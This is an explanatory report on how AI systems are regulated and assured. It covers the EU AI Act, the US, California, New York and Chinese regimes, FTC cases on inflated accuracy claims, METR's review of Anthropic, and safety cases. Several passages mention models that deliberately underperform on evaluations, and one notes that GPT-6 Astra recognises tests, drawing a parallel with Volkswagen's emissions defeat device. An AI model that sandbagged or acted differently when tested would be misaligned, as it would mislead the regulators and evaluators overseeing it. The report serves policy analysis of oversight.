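Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider assesses its own system, without an outside body, in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and policing.

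The eighth area is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, and common specifications are what the Commission can issue instead. Providers that have applied neither in full must go to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Medical devices and similar products go through their existing approval procedure, with the AI requirements added.

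Harmonised standards also matter for self-assessed systems. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees with this "presumption of conformity" has to show why. A good robustness standard could therefore settle in practice what "appropriate" means, but a weak one could protect a provider whose evidence is poor.

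Under the AI Act, a provider must assess a system again after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial. The FDA also lets manufacturers plan future changes, but it reviews each plan before approving it. A provider that assesses its own system under the AI Act decides alone what its plan allows.

Outside scrutiny can come later. A 2026 amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the office can enter business premises, order access to the system and appoint independent experts. An inspector who finds a test report with little evidence still has to argue that the system's level of robustness was not "appropriate".

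### The missing robustness standard

The first harmonised standard under the Act covers how a company manages its work. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write the standards, describes it as a standard for quality management systems, covering governance, documentation and control over a system's lifecycle. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. The standard supports compliance with Article 17, on quality management, and a provider can follow it fully even if its network fails often.

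Work on the robustness standard is much further behind. The European Commission replaced its original request for standards in June 2025, citing significant delays, and set a new deadline of 31 August. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. These include a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and the option of skipping a final vote. Yet DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the part on robustness. That part seems very unlikely to be ready this year. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

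The numbering is also confusing. Accuracy and robustness once shared a title, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract there describes a standard on transparency. Robustness is now Part 5, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists neither part among the major drafts.

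Work on cybersecurity has moved faster. According to DIN, a draft that covers adversarial examples was open for public comment until 15 July 2026. DIN says on its project page that the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a security goal. If the final version includes such criteria, it may be the first European text to specify how good a provider's defence against adversarial examples has to be.

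Because of the delay, the omnibus that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft, and now machinery, fall under their own sectors' laws, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

Systems on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 as long as its provider avoids a significant redesign. This gives the provider a reason to keep the old design, even if a new one would be more robust.

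### Evaluations of general-purpose models

Different rules cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

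These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026. Article 55 requires testing but does not set a result that the model must achieve.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a provider who doesn't follow it must show compliance another way. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the provider must run evaluations, which may be benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, or trials that test whether the model helps people do something dangerous.

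To address weaknesses in such tests, evaluators under the Code should try to bring out what the model can do, using at least the skill and resources of likely attackers, and should reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They can be given access to a version with few safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider looked early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

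The provider still decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines its own risk tiers, mostly in terms of capabilities, adds a safety margin and explains the choice to the AI Office. Its risk estimate can be a probability, a score or a description in words. Empirical evidence is therefore enough, and a provider with a statistical bound would get no formal credit for it.

The two sets of EU rules also use "state of the art" differently. It means accepted good practice in the Commission's request for standards, but in the Code it means the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. A chatbot's developer therefore faces a higher standard of effort than the provider of a recruitment system, at least on paper, though neither has to reach a particular result.

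The Code deals with change fairly well. Providers must update their report to the AI Office when something seriously undermines their earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable. For their most capable models, they must generally update it at least every six months. Six months is a long time between updates, given how quickly findings about GPT-6 Astra went out of date.

### Voluntary access in the United States

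An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a developer can release a model regardless of what the government's testers find.

Thirty days is longer than many outside testers get and allows dozens of attempts at a cyber range. It is too short to design a difficult test from scratch, since AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. The government's testers would therefore depend on tests they had prepared earlier, perhaps before they knew what the new model could do.

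What followed looked much less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

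This is harder for a developer to prepare for than an open licensing law. The FAA also settles required values case by case, but it records the agreed method in an issue paper. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Nobody outside the administration can tell whether a red-teaming result, a statistical bound or a promise about safeguards would get a withdrawn model back on the market. The government could publish the kind of evidence it wants and still keep the test items secret, so that nobody trains a model to pass them.

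### California, New York and private verifiers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on public disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and how they involve outside evaluators. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments.

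The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm from a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But it does not limit how likely such an incident may be. A developer could satisfy the duty to describe its thresholds by setting one at a one-in-a-million chance, or merely by promising to stop if a model seemed "highly capable". The developer must follow its own framework, so a vague framework is easier to comply with. The law does not require an independent audit.

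New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 with agreed amendments, takes a similar approach. The amended law mostly requires developers to explain what they do. It takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have forced developers and courts to argue about what risk is reasonable.

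Some reformers want the state to license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers, as a middle option between self-assessment and a government laboratory. The government would set the desired outcomes, such as a low risk of mass casualties, and each verifier would develop the tests and standards. The nonprofit Fathom promotes this model. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified under such a scheme a defence in lawsuits over injuries.

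Private verifiers could pay for scarce experts and change their tests much faster than a legislature can change a law. They could also choose test cases the developer has never seen, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of self-assessment. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient. A state could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself and withdrawing licences from verifiers who certify models that cause harm.

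A licensed verifier also can't produce evidence that nobody knows how to produce. If the desired outcome is a chance of catastrophe of no more than one in a million, the verifier's tests have the same limits as the developer's. The verifier could certify that the developer followed good practice, but a court might treat the certificate as if somebody had measured the risk.

### China's pass rates

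China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but it carries more weight in practice because many public chatbots must complete a security assessment and file it with the cyberspace regulator before launch. Unlike the EU and US rules, it specifies sample sizes and pass rates.

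The last column of the table shows what a provider that barely passes could claim, assuming a random sample from a much larger pool.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result | Failure rate ruled out, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | Above 4.5% |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | Above 11.7% |
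| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Above 7.6% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | Above 7.6% |

Testing both kinds of question is sensible, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the third test and fail the fourth.

The 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would still pass by chance about 17% of the time, and more often if the provider drew several samples and submitted the best.

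Because the 1,000 questions are a random sample, a pass supports a statistical guarantee, but only about the bank of questions they came from. The provider assembles that bank, and will get a better result from the same model if it writes easy questions. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and cover 31 risks. These include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also content that undermines national unity or "core socialist values", so the pass rate partly measures political conformity.

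An average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. For many of the risks, the question bank needs only 20 questions, or 1% of a bank of 2,000. A model could answer all 20 unacceptably and still pass easily if it did well on the rest.

A regulator cannot tell from the pass rate how often ordinary users will see an unacceptable answer. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 resembles the questions in the bank, and the model fails on 10% of those. It would give one unacceptable answer for every 10,000 prompts. Unacceptable answers could be far more common if users ask risky questions more often, or if attackers look for phrasings that make the model fail.

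### The regimes compared

| Regime | Kind of claim | Numerical threshold for performance | Who checks | After the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Any; test results are usual | None | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU, general-purpose models | Empirical | None; the provider sets risk tiers | The provider, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Updated report, at least every six months for top models |
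| US federal framework | Not public | Not public | The government | Not public |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's framework describes | None; the developer sets thresholds | The developer | New report after a substantial modification |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Statistical, about a bank of questions | Yes, such as 90% acceptable answers | The provider or a tester it hires, then the regulator | New self-assessment after an important update |

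The European and Californian rules use thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively, to decide which models they cover. These are not safety thresholds, since a model just below a threshold may be as dangerous as one just above it.

### Vague words and fixed numbers

Legislators have good reasons to avoid putting numbers in laws. Tests of AI become outdated quickly, as AISI found with its cyber ranges, so a law that required a certain score on a named benchmark could be obsolete before it applied. Changing a law is slow, and the EU's experience suggests that writing a technical standard isn't much faster. One number also can't suit every use. A 1% error rate might be excellent in software that recommends training courses but intolerable in software that sets insulin doses. With words like "appropriate", the same law can cover both and require more as methods improve.

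Article 15 lets a provider choose the metric, the test data and the level of performance it considers appropriate, then usually assess the result itself. Two competitors could therefore declare the same accuracy on very different evidence. An authority that objects has to argue about what "appropriate" means, probably after something has gone wrong. Honest companies suffer too, because they can't tell in advance how much testing is enough and may lose business to a rival that did less.

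China's standard shows that a number doesn't remove this problem, since a provider who writes the questions still has a lot of control over the score. It may be more useful for a standard to set the testing procedure. It could require the provider to name the metric and the passing result before testing, let someone else draw the test cases, and disclose the number of attempts and the confidence level. These rules wouldn't go out of date as models improve, and the passing result could still differ between a course recommender and an insulin pump. The people drafting Europe's robustness standard could do this, because the Commission's request calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable.

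## How overstated guarantees mislead oversight

Few people who rely on a safety claim read the evidence behind it. An engineer writes a report full of conditions, a manager shortens it, a marketing department shortens it again, and a school, hospital or official receives one sentence. Losing the conditions can turn a true result into a false claim, even if nobody invents a number.

### How a true result becomes a false claim

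Most overstated claims omit a condition that made the original claim true. The examples in this table are invented, but the changes in wording are common.

| What changes | Accurate wording | Inflated wording |
|---|---|---|
| One region becomes all inputs | A verifier proved that small changes, up to a stated size, cannot alter the label of 4,612 test photographs. | The classifier is provably robust. |
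| The ideal network becomes the deployed one | The proof covers the network when it computes without rounding. | We have proved that the device is safe. |
| An average becomes every case | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of answers to prompts like our sample are dangerous. | You can trust every answer. |
| "None found" becomes "none exists" | Testers spent 200 hours trying to get past the filter and failed. | Nobody can get past the filter. |
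| A component becomes the system | The program that checks insulin doses blocks every dose its model of the patient classes as unsafe. | The system cannot recommend an unsafe dose. |
| One version becomes its successors | Version 3 passed 3,000 random tests in May without a failure. | Our product fails less than once in 1,000 uses. |

The accurate claim about the filter would remain true even after somebody got past it, which shows how little it promised.

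Claims about components can easily overstate the reliability of a whole system because small failure rates add up. If a system needs ten components and each works in 99.9% of cases, independently of the others, all ten work in only 99.0% of cases, so the system fails about ten times as often as any one component. Updates have a similar effect, and the product's brochure may not change to reflect them. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, there is a 46% chance that at least one does so within a year.

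### "Certified", "verified" and "irrefutable"

A supplier could truthfully advertise a "certified neural network" that no authority has examined, because "certified" means something different in robustness research than it does in aviation. Robustness researchers call an image certified when a program has shown that small changes to it cannot alter the network's label, even if that label is wrong. A certified aircraft is one that an authority has examined and approved.

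"Verified" is even less precise. It can mean a mathematical proof, a set of tests or, under the definition Spain's AI agency uses, engineers reading through the code together.

*Verification of the learned model*, expert guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, describes formal verification as using mathematics to provide "irrefutable evidence" that a model satisfies formally specified properties. This is defensible if it refers to a correct proof of a mathematical statement, which rules out counterexamples. But verifiers have bugs, deployed networks round their numbers, and someone has to translate the original requirement into mathematics. Ashmore and colleagues treat that translation as a separate task requiring knowledge of both the application and the technology.

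The rest of their guidance is more careful. They ask developers to identify limitations and assumptions clearly, and to check properties that matter in use. For a driverless car, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. An applicant who quotes only "irrefutable evidence" leaves out this advice.

### Claims that American enforcers challenged

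The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Their best-known cases about AI accuracy concern test results rather than proofs but involve several of the same changes in wording.

Workado sold a program that classifies text as written by a person or an AI, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company made this claim for all types of text, but the model was trained to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was correct about 53% of the time. A customer who checked 1,000 AI-written blog posts would have expected the program to miss about 20, but it could have missed 470.

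The FTC later finalized an order barring Workado from advertising its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also publish a description of its evidence within a day of making such a claim. This is useful because readers can then see whether "98%" applies only to essays or to all text.

IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software for home security, advertised "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for this. No sample could have shown that the bias was exactly zero. If testers tried the software 10,000 times on each of two groups and saw no errors, the true error rate for either group could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. A difference that small might not matter to a customer, but IntelliVision claimed there was no difference.

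The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports that the algorithm was not among the 100 best that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested by December 2023. In January 2025, the FTC issued a final order that bars claims about accuracy or lack of bias without reliable testing.

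Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners, which more than 800 American schools had in 2024. The FTC alleged that Evolv deceptively advertised them as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the pupils without weapons set off an alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 pupils every morning. Meeting both of Evolv's claims was much harder than meeting either one alone, since a scanner that sounds an alarm for everybody detects every weapon.

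The Texas attorney general's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies is less clear-cut. Pieces sells software that drafts clinical notes, and Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are the same rate written two ways. The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", but no court ruled on whether they were. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately.

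To support such a rate with 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to sample from, but checking 300,000 at five minutes each would take a clinician 25,000 hours. The meaning of the rate also depends on whether it counts errors per summary or per statement. If a summary contains 20 statements, one error per 100,000 statements means one error per 5,000 summaries.

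The settlement addresses this ambiguity by requiring Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces paid nothing. Evolv's settlement was also non-monetary, although the company had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Penalties this light may not deter a company that can win customers with an exaggerated figure.

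Enforcement continued in 2026. Cox Media Group and two other firms paid $930,000 under finalised FTC orders for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026). The FTC also settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misrepresenting its products' performance, among other things. Neither case was about safety. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the FTC's current policy as a "dual approach": the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. Under this policy, a company that publishes a numerical claim faces more legal risk than one that makes vague claims or none.

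### Volkswagen's test mode

Unlike these companies, Volkswagen built a product that behaved differently when it was tested. Its diesel cars passed American laboratory tests for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported driving two of its models on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

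For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for its cars' high emissions on the road. In September 2015, after American regulators had threatened not to approve its next models, it admitted that the cars' software was designed to detect laboratory tests. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, and turned the pollution controls fully on when the pattern matched a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

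The laboratory measurements of the car's emissions were correct, and more repetitions would have produced the same reassuring results. The mistake was to assume that the car would emit as little on the road. Regulators face the same risk with language models that recognise when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often does.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the switch that detected emissions tests, so investigators could look for it in the software and prosecutors could prove intent. A language model can learn to recognise tests during training even if nobody wanted it to, and its weights contain no readable line of code that does this. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily cheating, and it may behave equally well in use.

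### METR's correction of a risk report

A developer's public account can also be more reassuring than its private one. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on risks that included AI speeding up AI research. Faster research gives outsiders less time to examine each model. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) passed this description on to investors.

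The private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the independent evaluator, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

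The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. The company reaches a threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

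METR separately estimated that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. On one index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Nobody could therefore be confident whether the true figure was above or below 2, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was too definite.

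In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can improve a developer's account, at least when they have access to the private evidence.

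Readers still can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself wrote.

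### Who pays and controls the assessor

Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the report's experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A school official who saw only the words "fully independent" could not have known this.

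Money can influence even an honest assessor. If applicants choose and pay their assessors, an assessor who rejects a product may lose that customer and others who hear about it. Wrongly approving a product may have no consequences for the assessor for years, because serious failures are usually rare. Applicants can also ask several assessors informally and hire the one who seems easiest to satisfy.

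Removing the fee solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid assessor may still depend on the developer for access. METR took no payment for its November work, and its arrangements with Anthropic have varied:

- For a pre-release summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.
- For a review of another part of the August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.
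- For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

The last arrangement is the best of the three for a regulator, since it at least shows where the gaps are. A veto is the worst, even if the developer never uses it, because outsiders can't tell how many reviews went unpublished.

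Most officials are in a weaker position than METR, which had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and still left considerable uncertainty. A school district buying scanners has nobody to do this kind of work, and even a national regulator may have few people who can tell a proof from a search that found nothing. Public evidence helps only if the reader knows it exists. People buying a home security system were unlikely to look in the published government data that showed IntelliVision's poor ranking.

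### What happens after the approval

An inflated claim does more damage if people drop other precautions because of it. Evolv told schools that its scanners would need fewer staff than metal detectors, cutting labour costs by 70%. Pieces advertised that its software wrote notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Both claims encouraged customers to remove or distract the people who might have caught the errors.

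Suppose a school's scanner misses 1% of weapons and a guard catches nine out of ten of those, so 0.1% get through. The school then buys a scanner that misses only 0.2% and dismisses the guard. Twice as many weapons now get through, but an official who looked only at the new scanner's certificate would record an improvement, because the scanner misses a fifth as many as the old one.

Certificates can also shift blame. After an accident, the operator can cite the certificate, the developer can blame the assessor, and the assessor can cite a clause limiting the certificate to one version under stated conditions. Some reformers propose giving certified developers a defence in lawsuits. This could encourage companies to seek outside scrutiny, but it would also make a lenient certificate more valuable, and victims might find that nobody is responsible for the part of the system that failed.

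Once approval or sales depend on a number, developers will focus on improving it and pay less attention to properties that are harder to measure. Researchers have produced many robustness proofs for small changes to images partly because such changes are easy to define. A low hallucination rate may not reflect omissions, although a clinical summary that leaves out a drug allergy can be as dangerous as one that invents a diagnosis. Similarly, METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but much of research consists of deciding what to try next.

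### The cost of demanding too much

If regulators respond to inflated claims by demanding perfect guarantees, they may keep out systems that are much safer than the ones they would replace. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region and driverless cars would kill 500. Waiting five years for conclusive evidence could lead to up to 2,500 more deaths, if the cars could have taken over all the driving immediately. These deaths would be ordinary road accidents, so people would be unlikely to blame the regulator for them.

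This argument is strong when the system would replace something with a known failure rate, as with driving or eye examinations. It is much weaker for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because no existing product carries that risk in exchange for the same benefit. Even for cars, comparing averages misses the risk that a faulty update can affect a whole fleet overnight, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

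Demanding too much can also lead companies to inflate their claims. If a regulator accepts only proofs, a company with a good product and honest test results has a reason to prove something trivial and call it a proof of safety. But a regulator can require accurate wording without requiring perfection. The FDA approved an eye-disease detector knowing how many cases it had missed. If the company had been able to claim that the device found every case, doctors might have told patients who tested negative to skip their next examination.

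## Which claims can support a high-stakes approval

A regulator who insists on accurate wording still has to decide how much evidence is enough. There are four main positions: demand a proof, accept a statistical bound that fits the harm, accept a disciplined process backed by a structured safety argument, or refuse or restrict approval. An approval can combine several of these.

### Four positions on acceptance

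Regulators have the strongest case for demanding proof where one failure could kill many people or where an attacker chooses the inputs. Sampling can't rule out such failures, but a sound proof covers every input in its domain, however rare.

Bensalem and colleagues reply that guaranteeing no failures is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. Aviation's record raises another objection. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the implementation against its requirements, although engineers rely mostly on reviews and testing and do very little formal verification. The paper attributes the accidents to wrong or missing requirements, and a proof against a wrong requirement wouldn't have helped. Supporters of proof can answer that engineers understand how conventional software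 works but nobody understands how a large network works, so aviation's good record may not carry over.

Supporters of statistical bounds start from the fact that people already accept some risk from cars and medicines. If a regulator will tolerate H harms a year from a product with N uses a year, and a failure causes harm with probability h, the failure rate must satisfy

p ≤ H / (N × h)

Suppose the tolerable harm, H, is one case a year, the system is used a million times a year, and a failure has a 1% chance of hurting someone. The highest acceptable failure rate, p, is then one in 10,000, and showing that the system meets it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. With ten million uses a year, it takes 300,000. Choosing H is a political decision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths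 caused by human drivers.

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample, so it is much better suited to frequent, limited harms (such as a missed diagnosis that a later examination can correct) than to rare catastrophes or attacks.

Other engineers would accept a disciplined process, because many serious mistakes, such as overlooking a hazard or mislabeling data, happen before anyone tests the network. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the evidence such a process should produce, from the requirements to the executable version on the aircraft. But a careful team can still produce a poor network, and the report leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

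The remaining option is to refuse approval when the evidence is too weak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that in fields such as aviation and medical devices, developers must show that their product stays below the regulator's maximum risk. A developer who can't show this has no claim to approval, even if nobody has found a fault. But refusal also keeps out useful products, so approval with a restriction is often better. If a wrong approval would do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the earlier formula, C/(B + C), requires 99.9% certainty. A restriction that reduces the harm of a wrong approval to ten times that of a wrong refusal lowers the requirement to 91%. The restriction has to hold in practice, as a speed limit built into a car does. A notice telling patients not to rely on a chatbot probably wouldn't be enough.

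None of the four works as a general rule. Demanding proof of everything would exclude almost every network that processes images or text, and a good process alone doesn't show how often the result fails. Regulators would do better to ask for the strongest claim that each part of the system allows, then restrict the system's use until the remaining doubt is tolerable.

### How an assurance case combines evidence

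An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The developer first specifies which pump is meant, what counts as routine use, and that "adequately safe" means reducing every hazard as far as reasonably practicable. The developer then splits the top claim into one claim for each hazard (blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection) and keeps splitting those claims until a piece of evidence directly supports each one.

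Suppose the pump used a network to recommend doses. The claim about low blood sugar might then need a proof about the program that blocks large doses, a statistical guarantee for the glucose sensor and an analysis of hardware faults. An assessor who is 95% sure of each could be only 85% sure of the claim, because the three 5% doubts can add up. Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can strengthen one another, but not if they share a mistake, as when two tests use the same faulty simulator.

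In an assurance case, the developer must also justify the conclusions they draw from a result. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from the useful claim it is meant to support. For example, "The model gave no dangerous answers to 30,000 random prompts" is a measurement. To support a claim about failures in use, the developer must also show that the prompts represent real use, that the judge reliably recognizes dangerous answers, and that the tested version is the one on sale. Most of the inflated claims in the previous section lacked this kind of argument.

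Large products need evidence from several companies. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, so that a manufacturer can build its argument on those of its suppliers. Somebody then has to check that the assumptions in these cases match. For example, a camera supplier's case may assume a clean lens, so the carmaker has to explain in its own case what keeps the lens clean.

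### Paper safety and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of an assurance case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" in which outside contractors produced large numbers of documents declaring the aircraft safe. His inquiry recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

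A safety case is prone to confirmation bias because its writer starts with the conclusion and looks for support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Commercial pressure makes the bias worse, particularly if the developer writes the case after finishing the product, when a bad finding would be expensive.

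One remedy is to require a search for defeaters, which are recorded reasons why part of the argument could be wrong. A defeater may contradict a claim, as when a supposedly impossible fault has already occurred, or show that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim, as when the test images all came from sunny days. Hawkins wants developers to look for defeaters after every step of the argument, followed by an independent review. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds the counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe.

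A structured argument can work on a small scale. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied one to networks that identify which lamp someone has connected to an aircraft's computer. They found several defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, in the machine-learning technology. Mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, so even a simple classification task can fail catastrophically.

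When nobody can remove a defeater, the decision depends on how significant the doubt is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The decision-maker can accept a minor doubt about that claim as a residual risk, but the case has failed if the doubt is significant and nobody can reduce it. A developer will be tempted to call every doubt minor, so the regulator should judge which ones are. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can examine them.

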